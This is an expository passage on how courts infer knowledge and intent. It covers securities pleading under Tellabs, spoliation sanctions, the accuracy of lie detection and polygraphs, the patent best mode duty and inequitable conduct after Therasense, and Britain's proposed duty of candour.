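Outsiders usually get emails like SuperValu's only through discovery. Congress made it harder to reach that stage in securities fraud cases. Ginsburg (2007) explains in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Issues* that the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 was meant to check abusive lawsuits. Under the Act, shareholders must set out particular facts showing scienter, the guilty state of mind that fraud requires, and those facts must support a "strong inference" of it. The Act also generally halts discovery until a judge decides whether the complaint is good enough. Shareholders must therefore make a case about an executive's beliefs before they can read the executive's emails, so they often rely on former employees, public statements and records of share sales.

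In a case against Tellabs, a maker of fiber-optic network equipment, the Supreme Court explained what makes an inference strong. According to Casebriefsco's *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd*, shareholders who had bought stock between December 2000 and June 2001 accused the company's chief executive, Richard Notebaert, of telling investors that demand was strong and revenue was at record levels when he knew the opposite. The Seventh Circuit had asked only whether a reasonable person could infer fraud from the alleged facts. Gibson Dunn (2007) reports that the Supreme Court rejected this test by eight votes to one because it ignored innocent explanations.

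In *Tellabs Inc v Makor Issues Rights Ltd*, the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to assume that the alleged facts are true, consider them together, and compare the guilty explanation with the plausible innocent ones. The complaint survives if a reasonable person would find the inference of scienter cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference. Tellabs pointed out that Notebaert apparently had no financial motive. The Court said that a lack of motive counts in the defendant's favor but is not enough by itself to defeat the complaint.

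If fraud and an innocent explanation are equally compelling, the shareholders' case therefore proceeds at this stage, although at trial they must show that fraud is more likely than not. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this too generous. If a jade falcon is stolen from a room that only A and B could enter, he argued, there is no "strong inference" that B stole it. The test may be even more generous if a judge takes its wording literally. Suppose the facts suggest a 40% chance of fraud, a 30% chance of an honest forecasting error and a 30% chance that subordinates kept the chief executive in the dark. Fraud is then the most compelling single explanation, so the case could proceed even though fraud is probably not the true explanation.

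When the case returned to the Seventh Circuit in 2008, the judges applied the new test and again let it proceed. They found it very hard to believe that none of the senior managers responsible for public statements about the company's main product knew that demand for it was collapsing. Under patent law's stricter test, a court can find that someone intended to deceive the patent office only if that is the single most reasonable inference from the evidence.

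### When the evidence has disappeared

Discovery gives people with damaging emails a reason to delete them. A court can respond with an adverse inference, which means that it draws a conclusion against a party because that party withheld or destroyed evidence. A skeptical buyer reasons the same way about a silent seller. Both inferences are weaker when the silence or the missing evidence could have an innocent explanation. Someone who deletes an email to hide it probably knows that it is damaging, but someone who loses a laptop may have lost helpful emails along with harmful ones.

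Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015, makes the sanction for losing electronic evidence depend on intent. It applies only if a party should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of the information. Some courts had previously allowed that presumption for mere negligence, but the drafting committee objected that carelessly lost information might have favored either side.

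To infer what missing emails said, and so what their author knew, a court must first establish what someone intended when the emails disappeared. Judges usually infer this intent from timing and from what the party chose to save. When the games company Epic sued over Google's app store, Google had let individual employees decide whether to save internal chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and told jurors they could infer that the lost messages were unfavorable to Google. The jury found for Epic, although nobody can say how much the instruction affected the verdict. Courts sometimes draw similar inferences from other misconduct during a lawsuit, as one did against the drug company Regeneron in a patent case.

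### How well people judge minds and lies

Even with good evidence, jurors have to decide which legal category a defendant's state of mind belongs in. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether ordinary people can apply the categories of the *Model Penal Code*. Participants read short stories that varied the main character's state of mind, then said how much punishment he deserved. They regularly distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, even without the legal definitions, but did not reliably distinguish knowing from reckless conduct. This confusion would have been harmless in the SuperValu trial, where either state of mind was enough for liability, but it could have mattered in the fryer case. The experiment was also easier than a real trial, because the stories described what the character was thinking, whereas jurors have to infer it.

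Jurors must also decide whether to believe witnesses, and lawyers have traditionally assumed that watching people testify helps. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports covering 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Professionals such as police officers were no better than anyone else.

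Many of these experiments used brief statements by strangers with little at stake, so cross-examination over several days may expose lies more reliably. The participants also had nothing to check the statements against. In *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students about lies they had caught in real life. Most recalled finding out later, from other people or from physical evidence. The SuperValu jurors likewise had emails to compare with the executives' testimony.

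### Polygraphs and brain scans

A machine that detected lies would make much of this unnecessary, but the polygraph measures arousal, so a frightened honest person can fail and a calm liar can pass. It records breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and an examiner compares the person's reactions to questions about the alleged offense with their reactions to other questions.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people who had not trained to beat them. It also thought much of the research was poor. Laboratory subjects who lie about a staged theft have far less to fear than real suspects, and in real investigations researchers often cannot establish who was lying.

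In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials. Edward Scheffer, an airman who was helping Air Force investigators with drug cases, had passed a polygraph test in which he denied using drugs. A urine test then showed methamphetamine. Scheffer said he had not taken it knowingly and wanted to use the polygraph as evidence at his court-martial. The justices held, eight to one, that the ban did not violate his right to present a defense, because experts did not agree that polygraphs were reliable. Four justices added that judging credibility is the jury's job, but another four doubted that a complete ban was wise. Most American courts still exclude polygraph results or admit them only if both sides agree, though New Mexico is more permissive.

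Brain scans have done no better. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, was charged with billing Medicare and Medicaid under codes that paid too much. As in SuperValu's case, a central question was whether he knew that the bills were wrong. His lawyers hired a company to test whether he was lying when he denied any intent to cheat. The company used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. He passed a first scan on one set of charges and failed a second on another. The company's expert blamed fatigue, reworded the questions and scanned him again, and he passed.

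In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the scans. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory, and the questions concerned events from years earlier. The expert could say only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. The defense had also arranged the scans without telling prosecutors, so it could have withheld a bad result, and Semrau risked nothing by taking them.

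Brain scans may eventually distinguish mental states better than jurors do. In *Predicting the Knowledge–Recklessness Distinction in the Human Brain*, Vilares and colleagues (2017) scanned volunteers while they decided whether to carry a suitcase that might contain contraband. A computer program could predict from the scans, with fairly high accuracy, whether a volunteer knew about the contraband or was only aware of a risk. But courts need to know what a defendant was thinking months or years before any scan.

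### Why a good test can still be wrong most of the time

The value of a test also depends on how common concealment is among the people who take it. Suppose that 5% of a group are concealing something, and that a test catches 90% of them but also gives a false alarm for 10% of honest people. In a group of 1,000, 50 people are concealing something and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest people. The chance that a flagged person is concealing something is therefore

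45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

About two thirds of the people who fail this fairly accurate test are honest. The same calculation applies to any detector, including lie detectors for AI models. The National Research Council considered a more extreme case of 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 loyal employees.

The test is much better at clearing people. Of the 860 people who pass, 855 are honest and five are concealing something, so someone who passes has about a 0.6% chance of concealing something. For a failed test alone to meet the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to below 4.7%. For a failed test to be right 90% of the time, the rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

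A failed test is more likely to be correct if there is already good reason for suspicion. If half the people tested are concealing something, a failed test correctly indicates concealment 90% of the time. Other evidence can also raise the probability of concealment. If three independent pieces of evidence are each three times as likely to turn up when a person is concealing something as when the person is honest, they raise the probability from 5% to 14%, then to 32%, and then to 59%. By comparison, Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that an observer's impression that someone is lying would raise it only from 5% to about 6%.

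These gains depend on the pieces of evidence being independent. A second failed test would raise the probability from 32% to 81% if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. But an honest person who sweats under questioning will probably sweat both times, so the second failure would raise the probability by less.

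## Best mode: a duty that examiners could not check

A patent examiner reading an application like Rubright's usually has only the application, whereas the SuperValu jurors could compare the executives' testimony with years of internal emails. Enforcement of the best mode duty therefore depended on lawsuits, which might come years later or not at all. In 2011 Congress ended that enforcement but left the duty in the statute.

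### The rule and its test

Courts often describe a patent as a bargain in which the inventor gets a temporary monopoly and the public learns how the invention works. Every applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. The best mode duty also requires applicants to disclose the best way the inventor knows of carrying out the invention. Markham (2011), in *Is Best Mode the Worst*, imagines a chemist who invents a way of making a drug and knows that adding water improves both the yield and the quality. The process works without water, so a patent that never mentions water can still satisfy enablement. But the omission breaches the best mode duty, and other chemists would have to spend time and money learning what the inventor already knew.

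Vacca (2012), in *Patent Reform and Best Mode*, traces the idea to the first US patent statute, of 1790, which gave accused infringers a defense if the patent did not contain the "whole of the truth" about the invention. From 1793 they had to show that the patentee meant to deceive the public. Congress first used the words "best mode" in 1870, for machines only. In 1952 it extended the duty to all inventions and dropped the older defense. After that, an accused infringer had to prove only that the inventor had a preferred mode and left it out, not that the omission was meant to deceive.

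As in Rubright's case, courts asked first whether the inventor preferred one way of carrying out the invention on the filing date, and then whether a skilled reader could use it after reading the patent. The second step protects inventors who omit what any skilled reader would supply. The USPTO's guidance for examiners, *The Best Mode Requirement* (2017), describes an application for a thermostat that did not name the clock motor used in the commercial version. The court found no concealment, since similar motors were widely advertised. The inventors of a laser failed the second step. They left out details of their preferred method of brazing its parts, and readers could not have worked these out because they contradicted the published advice on the brazing material.

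### What inventors could still keep back

The patent had to contain the best mode, but the inventor did not have to say which mode it was, so an inventor could comply with the duty and still tell readers very little. Markham gives the example of an application that lists several hundred similar compounds, one of which the inventor knows to be far more effective than the rest. The inventor has complied, but competitors may need months or years to find that compound.

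The duty also covered only what the inventor knew by the filing date. If Markham's chemist discovered the benefit of water a day later, the patent did not have to include it. One applicant developed a better catalyst after filing in Italy but before filing in the United States, and did not have to disclose it in the U.S. application. The cut-off could also hurt inventors who left out the best mode and later wanted to disclose it, because the patent office does not let applicants add new material to an application after filing.

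A larger gap concerned whose knowledge counted. Glaxo, the maker of the ulcer drug Zantac, benefited from it in the Federal Circuit's *Glaxo Inc. v. Novopharm Ltd* (1995). In April 1980 Derek Crookes, a Glaxo scientist, produced a new crystalline form of the drug's active ingredient. The new crystals were easier to filter and dry, but they flowed badly and were hard to measure out. Other Glaxo scientists solved this by turning the crystals into granules with a novel process called azeotroping. Glaxo applied for a British patent on the process, then abandoned the application and kept the process secret.

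Glaxo also sought a US patent on the crystals. Its patent officer, George Brereton, knew about the secret process and worried about the best mode duty, so he recommended against claiming medicines made from the crystals. Brereton later moved to another job, and Glaxo added those claims without disclosing the process. In 1991 Novopharm asked for permission to sell a generic version, and Glaxo sued. Novopharm raised the best mode defense only about two months before the 1993 trial, when Glaxo handed over documents that revealed the process.

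Glaxo's officials knew of the process and thought it the best. Crookes swore that he had never heard of it before the lawsuit, and said he worked in a different department from its developers. The trial judge wrote that if the officials' knowledge counted as Crookes's, there would clearly be a violation. The Federal Circuit held, two to one, that it did not count, because the statute refers to the best mode "contemplated by the inventor". Novopharm suspected that Glaxo had deliberately kept the process from Crookes. Judge Rich, writing for the majority, called this irrelevant. He reasoned that inventors in large companies cannot know everything their colleagues are doing, and that Congress had given judges no authority to treat deliberate isolation differently.

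Judge Mayer, dissenting, accused the majority of blessing "corporate shell games". Brereton had testified that he never consulted Crookes about the application, and Mayer questioned how Glaxo could have been sure what Crookes knew. He noted that Glaxo had managed the application, owned the patent and brought the lawsuit. Mayer accepted that an ordinary division of labor would not justify treating the company's knowledge as the inventor's. He would have treated it that way only if Glaxo had set out to hide the process from Crookes, and he wanted the trial court to find out whether it had.

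Mayer's solution would have required an inquiry into Glaxo's state of mind as well as Crookes's, but without it a company could easily avoid the duty. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not have helped Novopharm much. John Sham kept his own lawyer uninformed and stood to gain from it, whereas nobody showed that Crookes had avoided learning anything. Crookes owed the duty but was apparently innocent, and Glaxo, which profited from the silence, owed no duty. Insurance law deals with the same problem by specifying whose knowledge counts as the company's.

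### How often anyone was caught

The USPTO tells its examiners to assume that an application discloses the best mode unless they have evidence to the contrary, and adds that a proper rejection on this ground is "extremely rare". Markham searched the published decisions of the patent office's appeal board from 1981 to 2009 and found six best mode rejections. The board reversed the examiner in five and did not decide the question in the sixth. However, applicants do not appeal every rejection, and the office does not count how many its examiners make.

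Markham also searched reported patent cases in the federal district courts from 2005 to 2009. Judges discussed a best mode challenge in 50 of 7,891 cases, or 0.6%. The challenge failed in 37 of the 50, succeeded in nine, and survived an attempt to dismiss it before trial in the other four. The 0.6% figure slightly understates the duty's importance, because the 7,891 cases include some in which nobody disputed that the patent was valid.

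An earlier study by John Allison and Mark Lemley, which Markham cites, found a higher success rate. In written, final decisions on validity from 1989 to 1996, the best mode defense won 16 times out of 45, or 36%. Markham takes this as further evidence that the defense usually failed. But the same study found almost identical success rates for two standard defenses, obviousness and lack of enablement, so best mode's success rate was ordinary for those years. The two studies also don't establish that the rate later halved, because Allison and Lemley counted only final decisions, while Markham included interim rulings.

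Defendants who won on best mode at trial often lost on appeal. Between 2002 and 2009 the Federal Circuit affirmed one finding of a violation and reversed five.

We can't tell from these figures how many inventors obeyed. Best mode disputes would be rare if inventors routinely complied, as Markham acknowledges, but also if they routinely concealed and nobody found out. Suppose inventors hide the best mode in 1% of 10,000 patents and lawsuits expose half of those cases. The courts will find 50 violations, the same number as if inventors hid it in half the patents and lawsuits exposed one case in a hundred. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to take a random sample of patents and investigate what each inventor preferred on the filing date. Nobody appears to have done this. Even the failed challenges are weak evidence of compliance, since Glaxo defeated the challenge to its patent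 while keeping its best process secret.

### The case for abolition

Large manufacturers, including Eli Lilly, General Electric and 3M, wanted Congress to abolish the duty. They complained mainly about the cost of lawsuits over what an inventor had been thinking years earlier. By 2009, a patent suit with more than $25 million at stake typically cost $5.5 million. Accused infringers could also use the defense to obtain a rival's secrets. Dell, for example, used it to make an opponent hand over confidential source code.

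Nobody had shown how much of that cost came from best mode, though. In 2004 the National Research Council recommended abolishing or substantially changing the duty. But according to Vacca, it also found that best mode was a "distant third" among the state-of-mind issues that made patent suits expensive, behind wilful infringement and inequitable conduct (deceiving the patent office).

Uncertainty about the duty's scope was a stronger objection. Inventors did not know how much they had to reveal about parts of a product that the patent did not claim. According to Markham, Walmsley counted seven different standards in the Federal Circuit's decisions. In *Best Mode* (2002), Walmsley advised inventors to disclose more than the law seemed to require until the courts or Congress settled the matter.

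Critics also thought the duty achieved little, because the enablement requirement already made inventors explain their inventions and the best mode might be obsolete by the time the patent expired. They added that foreign inventors were unfamiliar with the rule and could break it unknowingly. Markham cites a survey that found such a rule in about two dozen countries, including Canada, India and Australia, although the National Research Council believed only the United States had one.

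The duty's defenders included makers of generic drugs, who rely on patents to learn how to copy a medicine and had also used the defense to attack those patents. They argued that without the duty, a company could patent an invention and keep the best version as a trade secret. IPdigIT's *Patents and or secrets questioning the best mode disclosure requirement* (2020) quotes a passage that describes this as letting inventors "have their cake and eat it too". Markham finds part of this argument circular, since withholding the best mode is dishonest only if the law requires inventors to disclose it. That is a fair answer to the charge of dishonesty, but not to the complaint that the public gets less in return for the monopoly, because competitors would still have to rediscover the benefit of adding water.

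### A duty without a sanction

Congress argued about the duty for six years. A House bill in 2005 would have abolished it. In 2007 the House passed a bill that kept the duty but removed the defense, and a Senate committee rejected a similar change by ten votes to nine. The compromise became law in the America Invents Act, which President Obama signed on September 16, 2011. Applicants must still disclose the best mode, but failing to is no longer a ground for canceling a patent claim or holding it "invalid or otherwise unenforceable". The change applied to every proceeding begun on or after that date, including suits over older patents. Applicants can also now claim the filing date of an earlier application that left out the best mode, which deals with the main difficulty for foreign inventors.

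The House committee repeated the critics' arguments that the duty was unique to the United States, subjective and often out of date by the time of a lawsuit. It kept the duty in the statute because it regarded disclosure as part of the patent bargain. Vacca points out that an applicant who hides the best mode now only has to get past the examiner, who has almost no chance of noticing. In the earlier disclosure model, Congress cut the expected fine for informed silence nearly to zero.

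Shortly before the Act, Markham had written that Congress should remove the defense if it cared more about the cost of lawsuits than about full disclosure. He preferred to serve both aims by removing the defense and requiring inventors to identify their best mode and keep it up to date. He expected honest inventors to comply with an unenforceable duty because it was the law, and dishonest ones to comply for fear that Congress might restore the defense or that a court would refuse to enforce their patents for inequitable conduct. Congress did not strengthen the duty, and in Vacca's view the Act's words "otherwise unenforceable" probably rule out the inequitable conduct defense too.

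Vacca considered whether the patent office could enforce the duty itself. Examiners can demand information from applicants, so they could ask whether the inventor had a best mode and where the application describes it. An inventor can bury the best compound in a long list without lying, but an inventor who was asked directly would have to point to the compound or make a false statement to a federal agency, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. A patent lawyer who knowingly passed on the false answer could lose the right to practice.

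Vacca concluded that this would not work, mainly because nobody would find the evidence. Accused infringers used to look for it because it could win them the case. It no longer can, and judges may refuse to let them demand it. Prosecutors must bring charges within five years of the false statement, and a lawsuit may not have exposed the evidence by then. Lawyers could also protect themselves by taking care not to learn what their clients preferred. The threat of prosecution might even discourage some honest inventors from applying for patents. He thought Congress should abolish the duty entirely.

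Some applicants still have reasons to disclose. Publishing the best mode stops anyone else from patenting it later, and it gives the inventor a narrower claim to fall back on if a court strikes down the broad ones. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* adds that American patent lawyers learned to include it, often work from templates with a section for the "preferred embodiment", and promised when they were licensed to follow the patent office's rules. Foreign applicants have no such habits, so the essay predicts that Americans will go on disclosing while foreign competitors keep their best versions secret or patent them separately later. If so, the duty now mostly burdens people who obey rules without being forced to. Love and Seaman, in *Best Mode Trade Secrets*, likewise expected patent owners to begin claiming both patent and trade secret protection for the same preferred version.

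No published study seems to have tested these predictions by measuring how often patents disclosed the best mode before and after 2011. The closest is *The Impact of the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act on Firms’ R&D Disclosure* (2020), which examined what companies wrote about their research and development. After the Act, this disclosure fell more at innovation-intensive companies than at others, and the effect was stronger at companies with more to fear from competitors learning their secrets. That fits the prediction of greater secrecy, but the study did not measure best mode disclosure in patents, and the Act changed so much of patent law that the best mode provision may have had nothing to do with the decline.

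## Duties of candor: patent applicants and public officials

Congress stopped courts from canceling patents over a hidden best mode, but it kept a defense called inequitable conduct, which lets an accused infringer defeat a patent by showing that the applicant deceived the patent office. The applicant's duty of candor exists because patent examination is one-sided. In a lawsuit, neither side normally has to volunteer facts that hurt its case, because the opponent will look for them. A patent examiner usually hears only from the applicant, not from competitors who may know of an earlier machine or article that rules out the patent. American legal ethics rules similarly require a lawyer who appears before a judge without an opponent to reveal the important facts on both sides.

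### What applicants must disclose

Rule 56 of the patent office's regulations requires inventors, their lawyers and anyone else substantively involved in an application to disclose what they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. The rule therefore covers people like Glaxo's patent officer, whose knowledge did not count under the best mode duty. The information is usually "prior art", meaning earlier patents, articles or products that may show that the invention was not new or was obvious. Since 1992 the rule has treated information as material if it would on its face justify refusing a claim, or if it contradicts what the applicant has told the examiner. The rule does not require applicants to search for prior art.

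Rantanen (2013), in *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, points out that the government itself normally punishes people who mislead it, but a private party, the accused infringer, brings the charge against a patent applicant. The accused infringer has a strong motive to investigate and can demand the applicant's files through discovery. It must prove that the applicant hid material information and intended to deceive the patent office. If it succeeds, the court refuses to enforce any of the patent, including claims that the hidden information did not affect.

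An example shows why losing the whole patent matters. Suppose an application contains sound claims worth $8 million and a doubtful claim worth $2 million, which the examiner would refuse after reading an old article. An honest applicant ends up with $8 million. If courts canceled only the doubtful claim, hiding the article would be profitable whenever it had any chance of success, because the applicant would keep the $8 million either way. If courts refuse to enforce the whole patent, hiding the article puts all $10 million at risk and is profitable only if the chance of losing the patent is below 20%. But this penalty does little to deter an applicant whose every claim depends on hiding the article, since that applicant would get nothing by being honest.

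### Easier proof of intent

The defense grew out of three Supreme Court cases from the 1930s and 1940s in which patent owners had fabricated or suppressed evidence. In one, officials and lawyers of a glass-machinery company wrote an article praising its invention, persuaded a union president to sign it as the author, and submitted it to the patent office. That deception was clearly deliberate, but later disputes mostly concerned documents that applicants had failed to disclose, and it is much harder to tell whether an omission was deliberate.

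From the 1980s, Federal Circuit judges made intent easier to prove by weighing it with materiality on a sliding scale, so a very important document could make up for weak evidence of intent. Some panels also inferred intent when an applicant *should have known* that a document was material, which replaced actual knowledge with constructive knowledge.

The sliding scale made some sense, because a competent lawyer is less likely to forget a decisive article than a marginal one. But lawyers do sometimes overlook decisive articles, and the scale made courts most willing to find deceit when the missing article was decisive.

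### *Therasense* and the stricter test

The Federal Circuit abandoned both shortcuts in *Therasense v. Becton Dickinson* (2011). The case concerned Abbott Laboratories' patent on disposable blood-testing strips for people with diabetes. Abbott had sought the patent since 1984, and in 1997 it argued that its strips were new because they worked on whole blood without a protective membrane. An older Abbott patent undermined this argument because it said that a membrane was used "optionally, but preferably" with live blood. Abbott's lawyer and its research director told the examiner that skilled readers would have thought the membrane necessary. A few years earlier, Abbott had told the European Patent Office that nearly identical wording clearly made the membrane optional, but it did not show those submissions to the American examiner.

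The trial judge held the patent unenforceable and a panel of the Federal Circuit affirmed, as Mondaq's *Full Federal Circuit Tightens the Standards of the Inequitable Conduct Defense* recounts. The full court then reheard the case and narrowly adopted a stricter test. As Goodwin (2011) explains, an accuser who complains of a withheld document must now prove three things by clear and convincing evidence:

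1. The applicant knew of the document.
2. The applicant knew that it was material.
3. The applicant made a deliberate decision to withhold it.

An accuser can no longer prove intent to deceive by showing only that the applicant should have known an undisclosed document was material. Judges must also assess intent separately from materiality, so strong evidence of one can no longer make up for weak evidence of the other. They can still infer intent from circumstantial evidence, but only if deceit is the "single most reasonable inference" from it. The patent owner does not have to offer an innocent explanation until the accuser has met this burden.

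A shareholder's complaint survives under *Tellabs* if the guilty and innocent explanations are equally compelling, but a charge of inequitable conduct fails in that case. It is less clear how much stronger the inference of deceit must be for the charge to succeed. Goodwin notes that some of the court's language suggests deceit must be the *only* reasonable inference. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a lawyer hid an article and a 20% chance that the lawyer forgot it. Deceit is the most reasonable inference, but forgetting may still be a reasonable one, in which case the patent would survive on the stricter reading.

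The court also tightened the test for materiality. The accuser must normally show that the patent office would have refused a claim if it had known about the hidden information. This "but-for" test is narrower than the patent office's own definition, so applicants can breach Rule 56 without putting their patents at risk. As an exception, "affirmative acts of egregious misconduct", such as filing a sworn statement that the applicant knows to be false, count as material whatever their effect. According to Jones Day's *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the court limited the loss of the whole patent to cases where misconduct had won the owner a claim it did not deserve.

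Four judges dissented and would have kept the patent office's definition of materiality. Judge William Bryson wrote that the majority came close to abolishing the defense. The but-for test does weaken the deterrent, because applicants can withhold a document without penalty if a court later decides that it would have made no difference. Still, when the case returned to the trial judge in 2012, he applied the stricter test and again found that Abbott had deceived the patent office.

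### How common were the accusations?

The majority thought a stricter test was necessary because accused infringers were raising the defense in nearly every case. It cited an estimate of 80%, which Rantanen traced to a 1988 essay by a committee of patent lawyers. The essay gave no data. The court also cited a 2009 study by Christian Mammen, which reported that the share of patent cases involving the charge had risen from 4% in 2000 to 40% in 2008. The patent office later repeated the 40% figure when it issued new rules.

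Rantanen found two problems with the reported increase. First, Mammen had counted documents in a legal database that was growing quickly. Rantanen searched the same database for "chicken" and found that the number of results had risen more than fivefold over the same years. Second, Mammen had divided the number of documents mentioning inequitable conduct by the number of cases, although one case can produce many such documents. In a sample of 93 patent cases, Rantanen found an average of 5.8 answers per case, which are the documents in which defendants respond to the accusations against them.

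Rantanen then counted the cases in which an answer contained the words "inequitable conduct" and the cases in which at least one defendant had filed an answer of any kind. The table gives both counts.

| Year | Cases mentioning inequitable conduct | Cases with an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 60 | 233 | 26% |
| 2008 | 863 | 2,093 | 41% |
| 2010 | 741 | 2,094 | 35% |
| 2011 | 706 | 2,453 | 29% |
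| 2012 | 698 | 3,277 | 21% |

The charge was therefore common in 2008, but not ten times as common as in 2000. Even these figures include some token accusations and a few answers that mentioned the term without making the charge.

*Therasense* cannot explain the whole decline, which began two years before it. In 2009 the Federal Circuit began requiring accusers to state the "who, what, when, where, and how" of the alleged deception. Rantanen also suggests that lawyers may have lost interest in a defense that rarely succeeded. Part of the last drop in the table, from 2011 to 2012, probably reflects smaller and more numerous lawsuits, because the America Invents Act had just made it harder for patent owners to sue many unrelated companies in a single case. The number of cases with the charge barely changed between those years, while the number with an answer rose by a third. *The Exergen and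 Therasense Effects* also examined the frequency of the charge over time and concluded that the 2011 decision was probably unnecessary.

Successful charges of inequitable conduct were always rare. In *The Federal Circuit and Inequitable Conduct*, Petherbridge, Rantanen and Mojibi found that the appeal court made a final ruling of inequitable conduct about 2.5 times a year from 1983 to 2010. For 2000 to 2008, Mammen reported 26 such rulings, compared with 94 in which the court found no breach and 15 in which it set aside the lower court's decision.

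Critics took this as proof that most accusations were baseless, but Rantanen points out that the worst cases may never reach a judgment. A patent owner who sees a damning email emerge in discovery has a strong incentive to settle before anyone else reads it. As with best mode, we cannot learn from court records how many applicants obeyed. *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense* argues for abolishing the defense. Rantanen, however, cites *Unenforceability*, in which Petherbridge, Rantanen and Wagner compared patents that courts had refused to enforce with other kinds of patents and concluded that the defense probably works better than most lawyers think.

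### Disclosing too much

Applicants who fear the charge can protect themselves by sending the examiner everything, since citing another document takes little effort and leaving one out might lose them the patent. According to Mondaq's *Therasense Inc v Becton Dickinson Co*, the majority in *Therasense* worried that this was burying examiners in marginally relevant documents. Rule 56 does not require applicants to say which documents matter most, so an examiner can miss a damaging article in a list of several hundred.

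Examiners seem to make little use of the lists applicants submit. Christopher Cotropia, Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat studied more than a thousand applications and found that when examiners rejected claims, they relied almost entirely on documents they had found themselves and rarely on those from the applicant. Examiners may have no time to read long lists. Another possible explanation is that applicants who know of a damaging article write their claims to avoid it before they file, so the examiner has no reason to use it. In that case the duty improves patents even though the rejections don't show it.

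In January 2025 the patent office began charging extra to applicants who cite more than 50 documents, with higher fees above 100 and 200. The fee discourages applicants from citing unnecessary documents, but a few hundred dollars is tiny compared with the value of a patent they might lose by omitting a relevant one.

### Correcting the record

Patent owners can also repair an omission after the patent issues. The America Invents Act created a procedure called supplemental examination, which UpCounsel's *Inequitable Conduct Meaning in Law Explained* describes as a way to disclose omitted information and prevent a later charge of inequitable conduct. The patent office decides whether the information the owner submits raises a substantial new question about the patent. If it does, the office re-examines the patent and may narrow or cancel claims. Accused infringers generally cannot then base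 a charge of inequitable conduct on the earlier omission. But the protection does not cover charges that an accuser had already made in detail in court, or lawsuits that the owner brings before the office has finished.

The owner does not have to explain why the information was missing, so nobody needs to establish what the applicant knew or intended. This means an applicant who deliberately concealed information can get the same protection as one who forgot to disclose it, although the patent office must refer suspected serious fraud to the Attorney General.

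### When the applicant hides the evidence of intent

Under the *Therasense* test, an accuser usually needs the applicant's private files. In *Regeneron v. Merus* (2017), the Federal Circuit considered a case where the applicant did not hand them over. Regeneron had sued Merus, a competitor, over a patent on mice engineered to produce partly human antibodies. Merus argued that people working for Regeneron had withheld four publications from the examiner. The trial judge found that the publications would have blocked the patent, and planned a second trial on whether Regeneron had meant to deceive.

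The judge never held the planned trial on whether Regeneron had intended to deceive the patent office. Instead, she drew an adverse inference that it had, as a sanction for its conduct in the lawsuit. Regeneron had failed to produce documents that it owed Merus, and had relied on its lawyers' accounts of their thinking while claiming confidentiality for papers that might have contradicted them. The Federal Circuit upheld the ruling two to one. Judge Pauline Newman dissented, arguing that misconduct in a lawsuit does not prove what someone intended years earlier when dealing with a patent examiner.

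Newman was right that the inference is uncertain, but if courts refused to draw it, a deceitful applicant could defeat the strict test by withholding the evidence it requires.

Courts can also refuse to help a patent owner who has behaved badly in connection with the dispute, under an older and more flexible doctrine called unclean hands. In 2018 the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that threw out Merck's $200 million verdict against Gilead on this ground. *Unclean Patents* (2022) proposes principles to limit judges' discretion in using the doctrine. Stites' *Inventorship Errors Can Render Patents Unenforceable* uses a dispute involving the packaging company Inline Plastics to warn lawyers that naming the wrong inventors, like omitting prior art, can lead to a charge of inequitable conduct.

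### Britain's duty of candour

The British Parliament is considering a duty of candour for the state. On April 15, 1989, a crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield fatally injured 97 Liverpool football supporters. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reports that an independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters. Other officials helped protect the police. Alton (2026), in *The Hillsborough Bill*, recalls asking for an independent inquiry after the disaster. The chairman of the Police Complaints Authority told the chief constable that he had done his best to "deflect" the complaint.

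The police and their lawyers had also altered many officers' statements, often to remove criticism of the police. Two retired officers and a former police solicitor stood trial over this in 2021, accused of perverting the course of justice. The judge stopped the trial because the statements had gone to a public inquiry without statutory powers, and in his view such an inquiry was not part of the course of justice. Even if the defendants had meant to mislead the inquiry, they would not have committed the crime they were charged with.

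The UK government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, in 2025. Its duty of candor applies to inquests and public inquiries, including inquiries without statutory powers. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version that left the House of Commons in July 2026, in which the duty has two stages. Public authorities and officials must first notify an inquiry if they have grounds to believe that their acts could be relevant, or if they hold information that is likely to be relevant. They need not search their records speculatively to find out. Once the head of the inquiry directs them in writing, they must give all the help they reasonably can.

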